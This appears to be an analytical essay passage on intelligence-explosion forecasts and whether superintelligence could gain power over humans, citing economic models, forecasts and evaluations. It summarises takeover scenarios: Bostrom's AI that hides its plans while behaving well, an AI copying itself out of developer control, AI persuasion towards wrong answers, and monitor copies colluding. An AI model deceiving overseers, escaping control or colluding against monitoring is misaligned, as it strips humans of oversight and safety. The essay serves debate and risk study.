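Here *s* is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily work on one task makes up for a shortage of work on another. The formula applies when *s* is below 1, which means the scarce tasks limit the total.

With *s* = 0.5 and 90 per cent of tasks automated, the cap is 100 times *L*. A factor of ten comes from moving all the humans to the remaining tenth of the tasks, which gives each of those tasks ten times as many people. The other factor of ten comes from unlimited work on the automated tasks, which partly makes up for the scarce human work. At 99 per cent automation the cap is 10,000 times *L*, so automating the next 9 per cent of tasks adds more to the cap than automating the first 90 per cent. If tasks couldn't substitute for one another at all (*s* = 0), the caps would be only 10 and 100 times *L*.

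This formula concerns only the shortage of human labour. Even if AI did every task, its experiments would still need chips. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought examines this objection using a standard economic model. If labour and computing power start out equally important and the chips stay fixed, unlimited labour can multiply the pace of progress by at most

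$$2^{s/(1-s)}$$

This gives a maximum speedup of 2 times at *s* = 0.5, about 5 at 0.7, about 30 at 0.83 and over 1,000 at 0.91. Economists have estimated an elasticity of about 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing. If the elasticity in AI research is similar, a million brilliant researchers would make it about five times as fast, and more intelligence would not speed it up further.

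Davidson doubts that the economic estimates apply to AI research. They come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, and an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of adding workers, whereas AI systems doing research would become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. He cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if everyone at a laboratory were as good as its best employee, and the median answer was six times. This is one of the few estimates of returns to ability in AI research, though it rests on eight people's guesses.

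The model can fail badly outside its range. A comment under Davidson's post describes a world with today's chips but only one AI researcher, Bob, who thinks ten times more slowly than a typical one. Someone in that world could use the same formula to conclude that billions of superintelligences would do only about four times as well as Bob, but real AI companies already outperform him by far more than that.

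Davidson also argues that researchers need chips only to run experiments, so when algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of ability. Sceptics answer that the experiments that matter are close in size to the largest training runs, and that a fixed stock of chips limits how many of those can be run. Davidson replies that algorithms kept improving over the past decade even though there were enough chips for fewer and fewer experiments of that size, because the largest runs grew faster than the supply of chips.

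The estimates depend heavily on this dispute. Ho and Whitfill report that Whitfill and Cheryl Wu earlier estimated labour and computing power to be good substitutes if small experiments are enough, but strong complements if researchers need experiments near the frontier. Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the algorithms that help most at large scale also take the most computing power to find and test. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), whose results Tadepalli uses, retrained older language models with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, of which only about 2.6-fold was independent of scale. The rest came from changes that help more as models get bigger. If future gains are similar, a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips would miss many of them.

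Davidson estimated a 10 to 40 per cent chance that software improvements alone could, within a year, produce gains that would otherwise take 100,000 times as much training computation.

### Whether each improvement pays for the next

Even without a shortage of chips, progress could slow because the easy improvements run out. Let *r* be the number of times that software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles once. Each doubling of efficiency then requires cumulative research to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). If AI does all the research, it also gets twice as much done per year after each doubling, because the same chips support twice as much AI labour. Each doubling therefore takes

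$$2^{1/r - 1}$$

times as long as the last. At *r* = 2 the factor is 0.71, so progress accelerates. At *r* = 0.5 it is 2, so progress slows. If the first doubling takes a year, ten doublings (roughly a thousandfold gain) take 3.3 years in the first case and 1,023 years in the second. At *r* = 1 every doubling takes equally long.

Most published estimates are close enough to 1 that their ranges include both outcomes. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates are 1.9 for language models (range 1.1 to 3.2) and 1.3 for computer vision (range 0.7 to 2.1). Ege Erdil and colleagues' 2024 study of chess programs gave 0.8. Tadepalli's estimate, based mainly on the falling cost of running models of a given ability, is 1.07 (range 0.45 to 2.5).

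Ho and Whitfill warn against putting much trust in any of these numbers, including their own. One of their methods uses counts of published papers to measure research effort, which leaves out much of the work of training models. Counts of language papers also omit work borrowed from other fields, such as the computer vision research that one language-model technique drew on. For output, they had only an average rate of improvement, which they had to assume was constant. The underlying model comes from studies of whole economies, where research inputs grow by a few per cent a year, so nobody has tested it on a workforce that multiplies a thousandfold.

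The chip shortage also lowers *r*. Ho and Whitfill guess that computing power accounts for about two-thirds of research input. They calculate that *r* falls to a third of its estimated value if more labour can still partly make up for missing chips, which puts all their estimates below 1. The same adjustment would bring Tadepalli's estimate of 1.07 below 1, and it applies because his model leaves out the computing power that experiments use.

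Tadepalli adds that an explosion needs two kinds of progress at once. AI has to run on less and less computing power, so that a fixed number of chips can support a growing number of AI researchers, and it has to take over the remaining human tasks fast enough to keep raising the cap. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of 200,000 simulations that varied his inputs across their plausible ranges. He says this figure isn't a probability, because the data are too weak to support one. Efficiency was usually the tighter limit, so better measurements of how fast it improves would narrow the uncertainty most.

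None of these models properly represents intelligence. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that they describe an explosion in the efficiency of AI labour. Ho and Whitfill observe that infinite copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would arguably change little. If a smarter researcher is worth far more than several ordinary ones, *r* may be too low. But if we measure output by how intelligent the systems become, progress may look slower. In *Performance Trends in AI* (2017), Sarah Constantin found that chess programs had gained playing strength at a roughly steady rate while computing power grew exponentially. Much has changed since then, but many measures of performance still show diminishing returns to computing.

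Ord also shows that the time taken by each round of improvement matters. In the simplest models, any *r* above 1 leads to infinite capability within a finite time. If every round takes at least a month, capability can't become infinite in a finite time, because only finitely many rounds fit into any period. Growth can still be faster than exponential, which is fast enough to transform the world. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) guess that there is about a 60 per cent chance that software would fit more than three years of progress into one, but only about a 20 per cent chance that it would fit in more than ten.

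Physical limits might stop the process sooner. Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, argued in *Brain Efficiency* (2022) that the brain already does nearly as much computation as is physically possible with the energy it uses. Critics dispute his physics, particularly the minimum energy he assumes for sending a signal along a wire. Even if he is right, a data centre can use far more power than a brain. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so a one-gigawatt data centre uses as much power as 50 million brains. His claim also sets no limit on how much software could improve.

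### Why harder ideas do not mean an end to growth

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and colleagues, 2020) provides the best-known evidence of falling returns to research. It divides the rate of progress in several fields by the number of researchers. Keeping up the doubling of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Across the American economy, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has fallen somewhat. Each researcher therefore contributes about one forty-first as much to growth as in the 1930s, and that contribution has halved roughly every 13 years.

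This supports Chollet's observation that science has needed more and more effort to keep up its pace, but the consequences for AI vary greatly between fields. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about 20 times over four decades, while the number of researchers doubled about four times. That makes *r* about 5, even though each researcher achieved far less than before. For the whole economy, *r* is roughly a third. At that value, each doubling of productivity requires cumulative research to grow eightfold, so a fixed number of researchers would need much longer for each doubling than for the one before. They would still eventually achieve each one, so falling research productivity slows growth without setting a ceiling.

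Other economists dispute the cause of the decline. In *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (2024), Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu argue that part of it arose because research expanded to include people less suited to it. That part wouldn't affect AI, because the best AI researcher can be copied. In *Growth Is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (2025), Fort, Goldschlag, Liang and colleagues followed American firms over 45 years and found that researchers had become more productive at producing patents, and that the slowdown came mainly from parts of growth unrelated to patenting. Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas, but if the finding is right, AI could produce many more inventions without removing whatever is holding growth back.

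### Two forecasts for the economy

The economist Tyler Cowen thinks people and institutions are a large part of what holds growth back. He responded to Amodei's forecast in *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (Marginal Revolution, 2024), writing that human imperfections and legal and institutional constraints are a bigger obstacle than Amodei believes. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (2025), he guessed that AI would add about half a percentage point to annual growth. He argues that human bottlenecks matter more as AI becomes more productive. If AI finds good drugs ten times as fast, for example, regulatory approval becomes the bottleneck. Large parts of the economy, such as government and universities, also change slowly.

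In *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, a 2025 episode of Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu said they thought an intelligence explosion was implausible, but predicted that the economy would eventually double every year or two. They had left Epoch AI to co-found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. Their forecast relies on broad automation and physical capital rather than brilliant research. Today a firm that buys more machines soon runs short of people to operate them. If AI and robots could do every job, firms could manufacture workers too. If the stock of factories, chips and robots could then copy itself within a year, output would double every year, even without new ideas.

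Over 40 years, Cowen's extra half a percentage point of annual growth would make an economy that otherwise grows at 2 per cent about 22 per cent larger. An economy that doubles every year grows a thousandfold in ten. Much of this gap depends on how many tasks people still do. If we apply Tadepalli's formula to the whole economy, with *s* = 0.5, making a tenth of all tasks effectively free raises output by at most 23 per cent, close to Cowen's figure. Automating half of all tasks could raise output up to fourfold, and automating everything removes the limit. Cowen's forecast therefore requires most work to remain unautomated for decades. Laws and habits could slow automation that much, but firms and countries that adopted AI would gain a growing advantage over those that didn't.

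### What had changed by late 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both reported in 2026 that AI was speeding up their own research. Tadepalli notes that each developer publishes different statistics and that it is unclear which would help forecast an explosion. Anthropic staff sorted the company's model research into 378 task categories and rated how far AI had automated each, but published only the overall shares.

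Workers' impressions of how much AI speeds them up are a poor substitute for measurement. In early 2025 the evaluation group METR ran a randomised trial in which 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks, some with AI tools and some without. The programmers believed that AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, but it had made them 19 per cent slower. AI has improved enormously since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but people may still misjudge the effect. Even an accurate figure for one activity can overstate the effect on a whole job. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it ten times as fast, the whole job goes only 1.8 times as fast.

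METR also tracks the length of the software tasks that AI can complete in half of its attempts, measured by how long they take a skilled human. Since 2023 this length has doubled about every 131 days, faster than over the whole period from 2019 to 2025. Tadepalli uses an estimate that better software accounts for 46 per cent of this growth and additional computing power for the rest. If the stock of chips had stayed fixed and software had improved at the same pace, growth would have been less than half as fast. Researchers would have had to more than double the pace of software progress to make up the difference.

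Forecasts have nevertheless moved earlier. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. A major reason for the change was AI's rapid progress in mathematics. That progress is strong evidence about how well AI will reason, but because mathematicians don't need experiments, it is little help in predicting how much a shortage of chips for experiments would slow AI researchers.

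Erdil has also changed his forecast. In the 2025 podcast, he and Besiroglu expected full automation no earlier than 2045. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave a median date of 2040. He also gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would yield AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median is still ten years later than Patel's date, but the two forecasts concern different events. AI could match every expert well before anyone has built enough chips and robots to do all the work.

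## Forecasting, strategy and power over opponents

Success against an opponent depends on relative ability. A slightly better chess player may win most games, but if both players improve equally, neither gains an advantage. Extra intelligence could therefore decide who holds power even if it added little to science.

### How intelligence could turn into power

Nick Bostrom gave the standard account in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of one chapter, lists six "cognitive superpowers" that would matter to an AI trying to take control of the world: improving its own intelligence, strategising, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilisation, so an AI that merely hacked better than any human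 expert would not qualify.

An AI could start with one superpower and use it to get the others. Skill at AI research would let it build social skills, hacking would bring it money and hardware, and money would pay for more research. In Bostrom's scenario, researchers build an AI that helps improve itself, and it gradually takes over that work until its intelligence grows explosively. It then plans in secret while behaving well, and acts openly once nobody can stop it. By that point it has a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination.

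Such a lead would have to be enormous. Readers of Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014) discuss an estimate that a team with a budget of $1 billion would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano comments that even this would give the team only a modest share of world output ($10 trillion, compared with roughly $80 trillion a year for the world). Another reader answers that the team could steal what it didn't produce. Christiano thinks governments would be more likely to seize a very productive firm's assets than to lose their own to the firm, because war takes equipment and people. He concludes that a decisive lead depends mostly on a fast jump in ability that surprises the world, the possibility Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued about.

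The same readers disagree about the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, which each began with a few hundred men. The Spaniards had better weapons, immunity to the diseases they brought, and many local allies, so superior intelligence explains little of their success. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, replies that an AI could find allies too. It might advise one side in a human war and end up in charge. The conquests at least show that a small group can defeat a far larger one without first owning most of the wealth.

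Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, updated the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their case doesn't depend on how a superintelligence would gain power. Someone who plays against a strong chess program can't predict its moves but can predict who will win, and they think the same holds for a conflict with a superintelligence. In the book's online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 6*, they call trying to contain such a system or keep up with it "a dicey affair". In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), including Yudkowsky and Soares, point to Go, where programs went within a year from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best.

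The book does describe one possible route in a story about an AI called Sable. Sable copies itself out of its developer's control and creates a virus. People desperate for a cure then give Sable computing power and access to laboratories, which it uses to become more intelligent and eventually to build robots and nanotechnology.

Go is a weaker precedent than it looks because both players start with an empty board, whereas in a conflict with AI, humans would start out owning the power stations, factories and armies. In the story, people give Sable what it lacks, so much depends on how easily an AI could trick people or make them desperate.

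### The engineer and the chief executive

In their 2022 essay *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman first argue that an AI's human opponents would have AI tools of their own. People tend to imagine unaided humans, who would lose as they do at chess. Barak and Edelman therefore compare two firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and the other made up entirely of AI.

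They distinguish work that people can judge when it is finished, such as a bridge design or a program that passes its tests, from strategies that nobody can judge until years later. They call an AI that does only the first kind of work "short-term". If short-term AIs supply most of the useful ability, humans can have nearly all of it without building anything that has plans of its own. AIs with long-term goals could then take over only if they were far more useful than any others in several important fields.

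Barak and Edelman doubt this mainly because the world is chaotic: small errors in what a forecaster knows grow until they swamp the forecast. Suppose that errors double every day. If the first measurement is off by *e*, and a forecast becomes useless once its error reaches *E*, it stays useful for

$$T = \log_2 \frac{E}{e} \text{ days}$$

If errors double every day, measurements 1,000 times better extend a forecast by log₂ 1,000, or about ten days, and measurements a million times better extend it by about 20. For the same logarithmic reason, a computer 1,000 times faster could handle only ten more switches in 3-SAT. Beyond the forecast horizon, a simple rule such as the seasonal average does as well as the best model. Skill helps most at intermediate ranges, where the answer is neither obvious nor unknowable.

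They add that long-term skill is hard to train. Many AIs learn by trial and error from a reward that comes at the end of a task. If each step has a 5 per cent chance of leading to a dead end, about 60 per cent of attempts last ten steps, but only 0.6 per cent last 100, which leaves the AI with almost no successes to learn from.

Barak and Edelman argue that most of Bostrom's superpowers are the skills of engineers and scientists rather than of rulers. They are sceptical about manipulation because even a large advantage in intelligence can be of little help, as when a person tries to talk a dog out of a bone. They expect chaos to matter most in strategising. They also doubt that a board would trust an AI chief executive whose plan had no explanation short enough for people to follow.

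Barak and Edelman support their argument with Swedish army test scores, which Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues had compiled by occupation. Doctors averaged about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, higher than roughly 88 per cent of men. Heads of firms with at least 250 employees averaged about 0.85, higher than about 80 per cent of men, although they earned three times as much as the doctors. Members of parliament averaged about 0.7. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent.

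That inference is weak, partly because medical schools select for academic ability while boards also select for confidence, connections and experience. If success in business depended equally on nine unrelated traits, including intelligence, and the best 1 per cent of people overall became executives, they would average only about 0.9 standard deviations above the mean on each trait. That is close to the Swedish figure, even though every extra point of intelligence would still make them better at the job. The scores also rise with firm size, from 0.4 for heads of firms with 10 to 24 employees to 0.6 for those with 25 to 249. Running a larger firm presumably takes longer-range planning, so this goes against the claimed pattern.

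Barak and Edelman reply that companies that pay so much would hire cleverer people if it helped. This is good evidence that boards find something else harder to get than a little more intelligence. But like the other studies of human ability, it covers a narrow range of minds.

### Steering without seeing far ahead

A strategist can influence the distant future without predicting it. If someone measures the same chaotic system once a day and pushes it back towards a chosen course, each push removes all of the deviation except the measurement error *e*, which doubles by the next day. The system therefore never strays further than 2*e* from its course, however long the plan lasts. Measurements that are 1,000 times more accurate keep it 1,000 times closer to the course, while the same improvement gave the forecaster only ten extra days of useful prediction.

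Physicists have done something similar with real systems. Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed in *Controlling Chaos* (1990) that small, well-timed adjustments can hold a chaotic system on a chosen path. The method works only if the system responds to the adjustments someone is able to make. Nobody has enough influence over a whole economy to steer it so precisely, and opponents also act to counter attempts to steer them.

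Short-term advantages can still accumulate. A trader with a 52 per cent chance of winning each of 1,000 equal, independent bets will finish ahead about nine times in ten, even if they can't predict prices a decade ahead. Gwern has argued that a small advantage per decision can decide the outcome. A reader commented on Barak and Edelman's essay that its argument has to rule out every strategy humans can't match, because an AI needs to find only one.

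In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) similarly objects that the possible outcomes of real decisions multiply too fast for any computer to evaluate them all. Human strategists can't evaluate them all either, so an AI needs only to choose better than they do to have an advantage.

Humans could still use AI tools to gain the same short-term advantages, but it is less clear whether the humans would then contribute anything. As Barak and Edelman acknowledge, teams of humans and chess programs consistently beat programs alone in the 1990s and 2000s, but no major tournament of that kind seems to have taken place since AlphaZero, presumably because the human no longer helps. A chief executive who must approve every decision could become a handicap in the same way if business rewards speed. But unlike chess players, businesses have to reassure customers and obey laws, so humans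 may still be useful there.

### Hands, allies and sudden jumps

In a 2016 talk, *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*, the programmer Maciej Cegłowski imagined the physicist Stephen Hawking, who was almost completely paralysed, trying to get a cat into a carrier. Hawking couldn't talk an unwilling cat into going in, however well he could model its behaviour. The example shows that a mind needs some way to act on the world, but not that one is hard to find. Hawking could have asked someone else to pick up the cat, and an AI with money and an internet connection can hire people.

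*Superintelligence 8* reports that the computer scientist Ernest Davis questioned the usual comparison with other animals. Bostrom stresses that a small increase in brain size gave humans enormous power over chimpanzees, but Davis answers that much larger increases earlier in evolution had no such effect. An elephant's brain is far bigger than a mouse's, for example, but elephants don't dominate the world. Perhaps humans crossed a threshold, such as language, that a superintelligence would not cross again.

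Katja Grace argues in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) that money, allies, a good reputation and legal rights also bring power, and that humans would start with far more of them than a new AI. Much of human success also comes from cooperation, so an AI would have to outdo organisations rather than individuals. This is a strong argument that an AI acting alone could not overpower humans on its first day. The argument weakens as companies and governments give AIs budgets, passwords and authority because doing so is profitable.

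Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, pointed out in a 2020 interview with 80,000 Hours that the classic arguments assume a sudden jump in one system's abilities. If AI improves gradually in many places, people will see smaller failures first and can correct them, and no system will be much stronger than all its rivals.

Christiano made a similar point in 2014, but now thinks the jump could be close. In a November interview, Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gives a one-in-three chance that a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year unless developers slow down. He adds that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could be so capable that humans would have little chance of competing with it.

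### Tests of foresight, persuasion and business sense

In April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams of them, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interest. They think chance limits performance in both areas and that skilled people are already near that limit.

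The Forecasting Research Institute tests the first prediction with ForecastBench, which asks people and AI models about events that haven't happened yet, so nobody can look up the answers. ForecastBench uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. In October 2025 the institute reported a score of 0.081 for superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, and 0.101 for the best AI model. If AI scores kept improving along a straight line, AI would match superforecasters in about November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028.

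Those scores are too old to show how the models of late 2026 compare with superforecasters. To refute the prediction, AI would have to clearly beat the superforecasters, not just match them, and nobody knows how much better a forecaster could do. If every event had a true chance of either 90 or 10 per cent, a forecaster who knew each chance exactly would still average a score of 0.09. The superforecasters' score could therefore be near the best possible or far from it, depending on how predictable the questions were.

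Early evidence went against the second prediction. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues paid people for correct quiz answers while either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human, who could earn a bonus for success, tried to steer them towards a right or wrong answer. People followed the AI's suggestion about 68 per cent of the time and the humans' about 60 per cent. The AI was also better at steering people towards wrong answers, which cost the quiz takers money. But the human persuaders had no special training, and the quiz takers stood to lose only a small bonus, which is very different from control of a laboratory.

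Larger models seem only modestly more persuasive. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), had 19 models discuss political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Each tenfold increase in training computation increased the shift in opinion by about 1.6 percentage points. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its effect by up to 51 per cent, but often made it less accurate. Within the range tested, these results support Barak and Edelman's doubts about manipulation fairly well, though a superintelligence might find methods that none of these models used.

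Running a business tests planning more directly. In 2025 Anthropic let Claude run a small shop in its office for about a month. Claude lost money, sold metal cubes below cost and let staff talk it into discounts. Andon Labs, which worked on that trial, also runs Vending-Bench, a simulation in which an AI starts with $500 and manages a vending machine. In the version released in November 2025, which covers a simulated year, the best model at the time finished with about $5,500 on average. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about $8,000 in February 2026. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy would earn about $63,000.

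We can learn little about chaos from these failures, because the AIs lost money through bad prices and poor bargaining, which a competent shopkeeper would have avoided without predicting far ahead. The gap between $8,000 and $63,000 also suggests that greater skill can earn much more money over a whole year, at least in a simulated market much simpler than a real one.

### When both sides have AI

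Barak, who now also works on alignment at OpenAI, no longer relies mainly on the limits of foresight. In *All Watched Over* (2026), a post on his blog Windows on Theory, he expects AI to become "far more intelligent than we are" but says people can still choose who holds power. In another post there, *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), he writes that a much more intelligent player could predict an opponent's strategy and use moves the opponent doesn't know exist. He also describes a recent OpenAI model as clearly able to "conceive and execute long-term plans", because it refuted an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry. But that was short-term work by the definition in his 2022 essay, since mathematicians could check the proof as soon as it was finished.

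*Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (Windows on Theory, 2025) argues that the danger from a hostile superintelligence depends on how strong its rivals are. The essay's example is North Korea, which has more than 50 nuclear bombs and might have ruled the world with them 200 years ago, but is poor and isolated today because other states are stronger. By the same reasoning, a single hostile superintelligence with no rivals would doom humanity, while one among many might not. If intelligence grows with computing power, and defenders have much more computing power than attackers, the defenders should usually be able to keep control.

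That works only if the defenders' AIs stay on their side. Barak compares using one copy of a model to monitor another with asking a student to supervise his twin brother's exam. He thinks such monitoring works now because each copy does its assigned task instead of pursuing a shared plan, but he accepts that this could change. In the scenario Yudkowsky and Soares fear, it would change, and the extra computing power would then work against the defenders.

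A lead of one model generation may also matter more than computing power. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in December 2026, reports that both OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. Returns can be this steep when a single failure ends the attempt, because small gains at each step multiply, as in the earlier example of a hundred-step task.

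The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, and nobody was defending the network. A defender with an equally good AI might have found the weaknesses first or noticed the intrusion. Barak expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, because it makes fixing and monitoring software cheap even for small organisations, but he thinks attackers may adopt it sooner.
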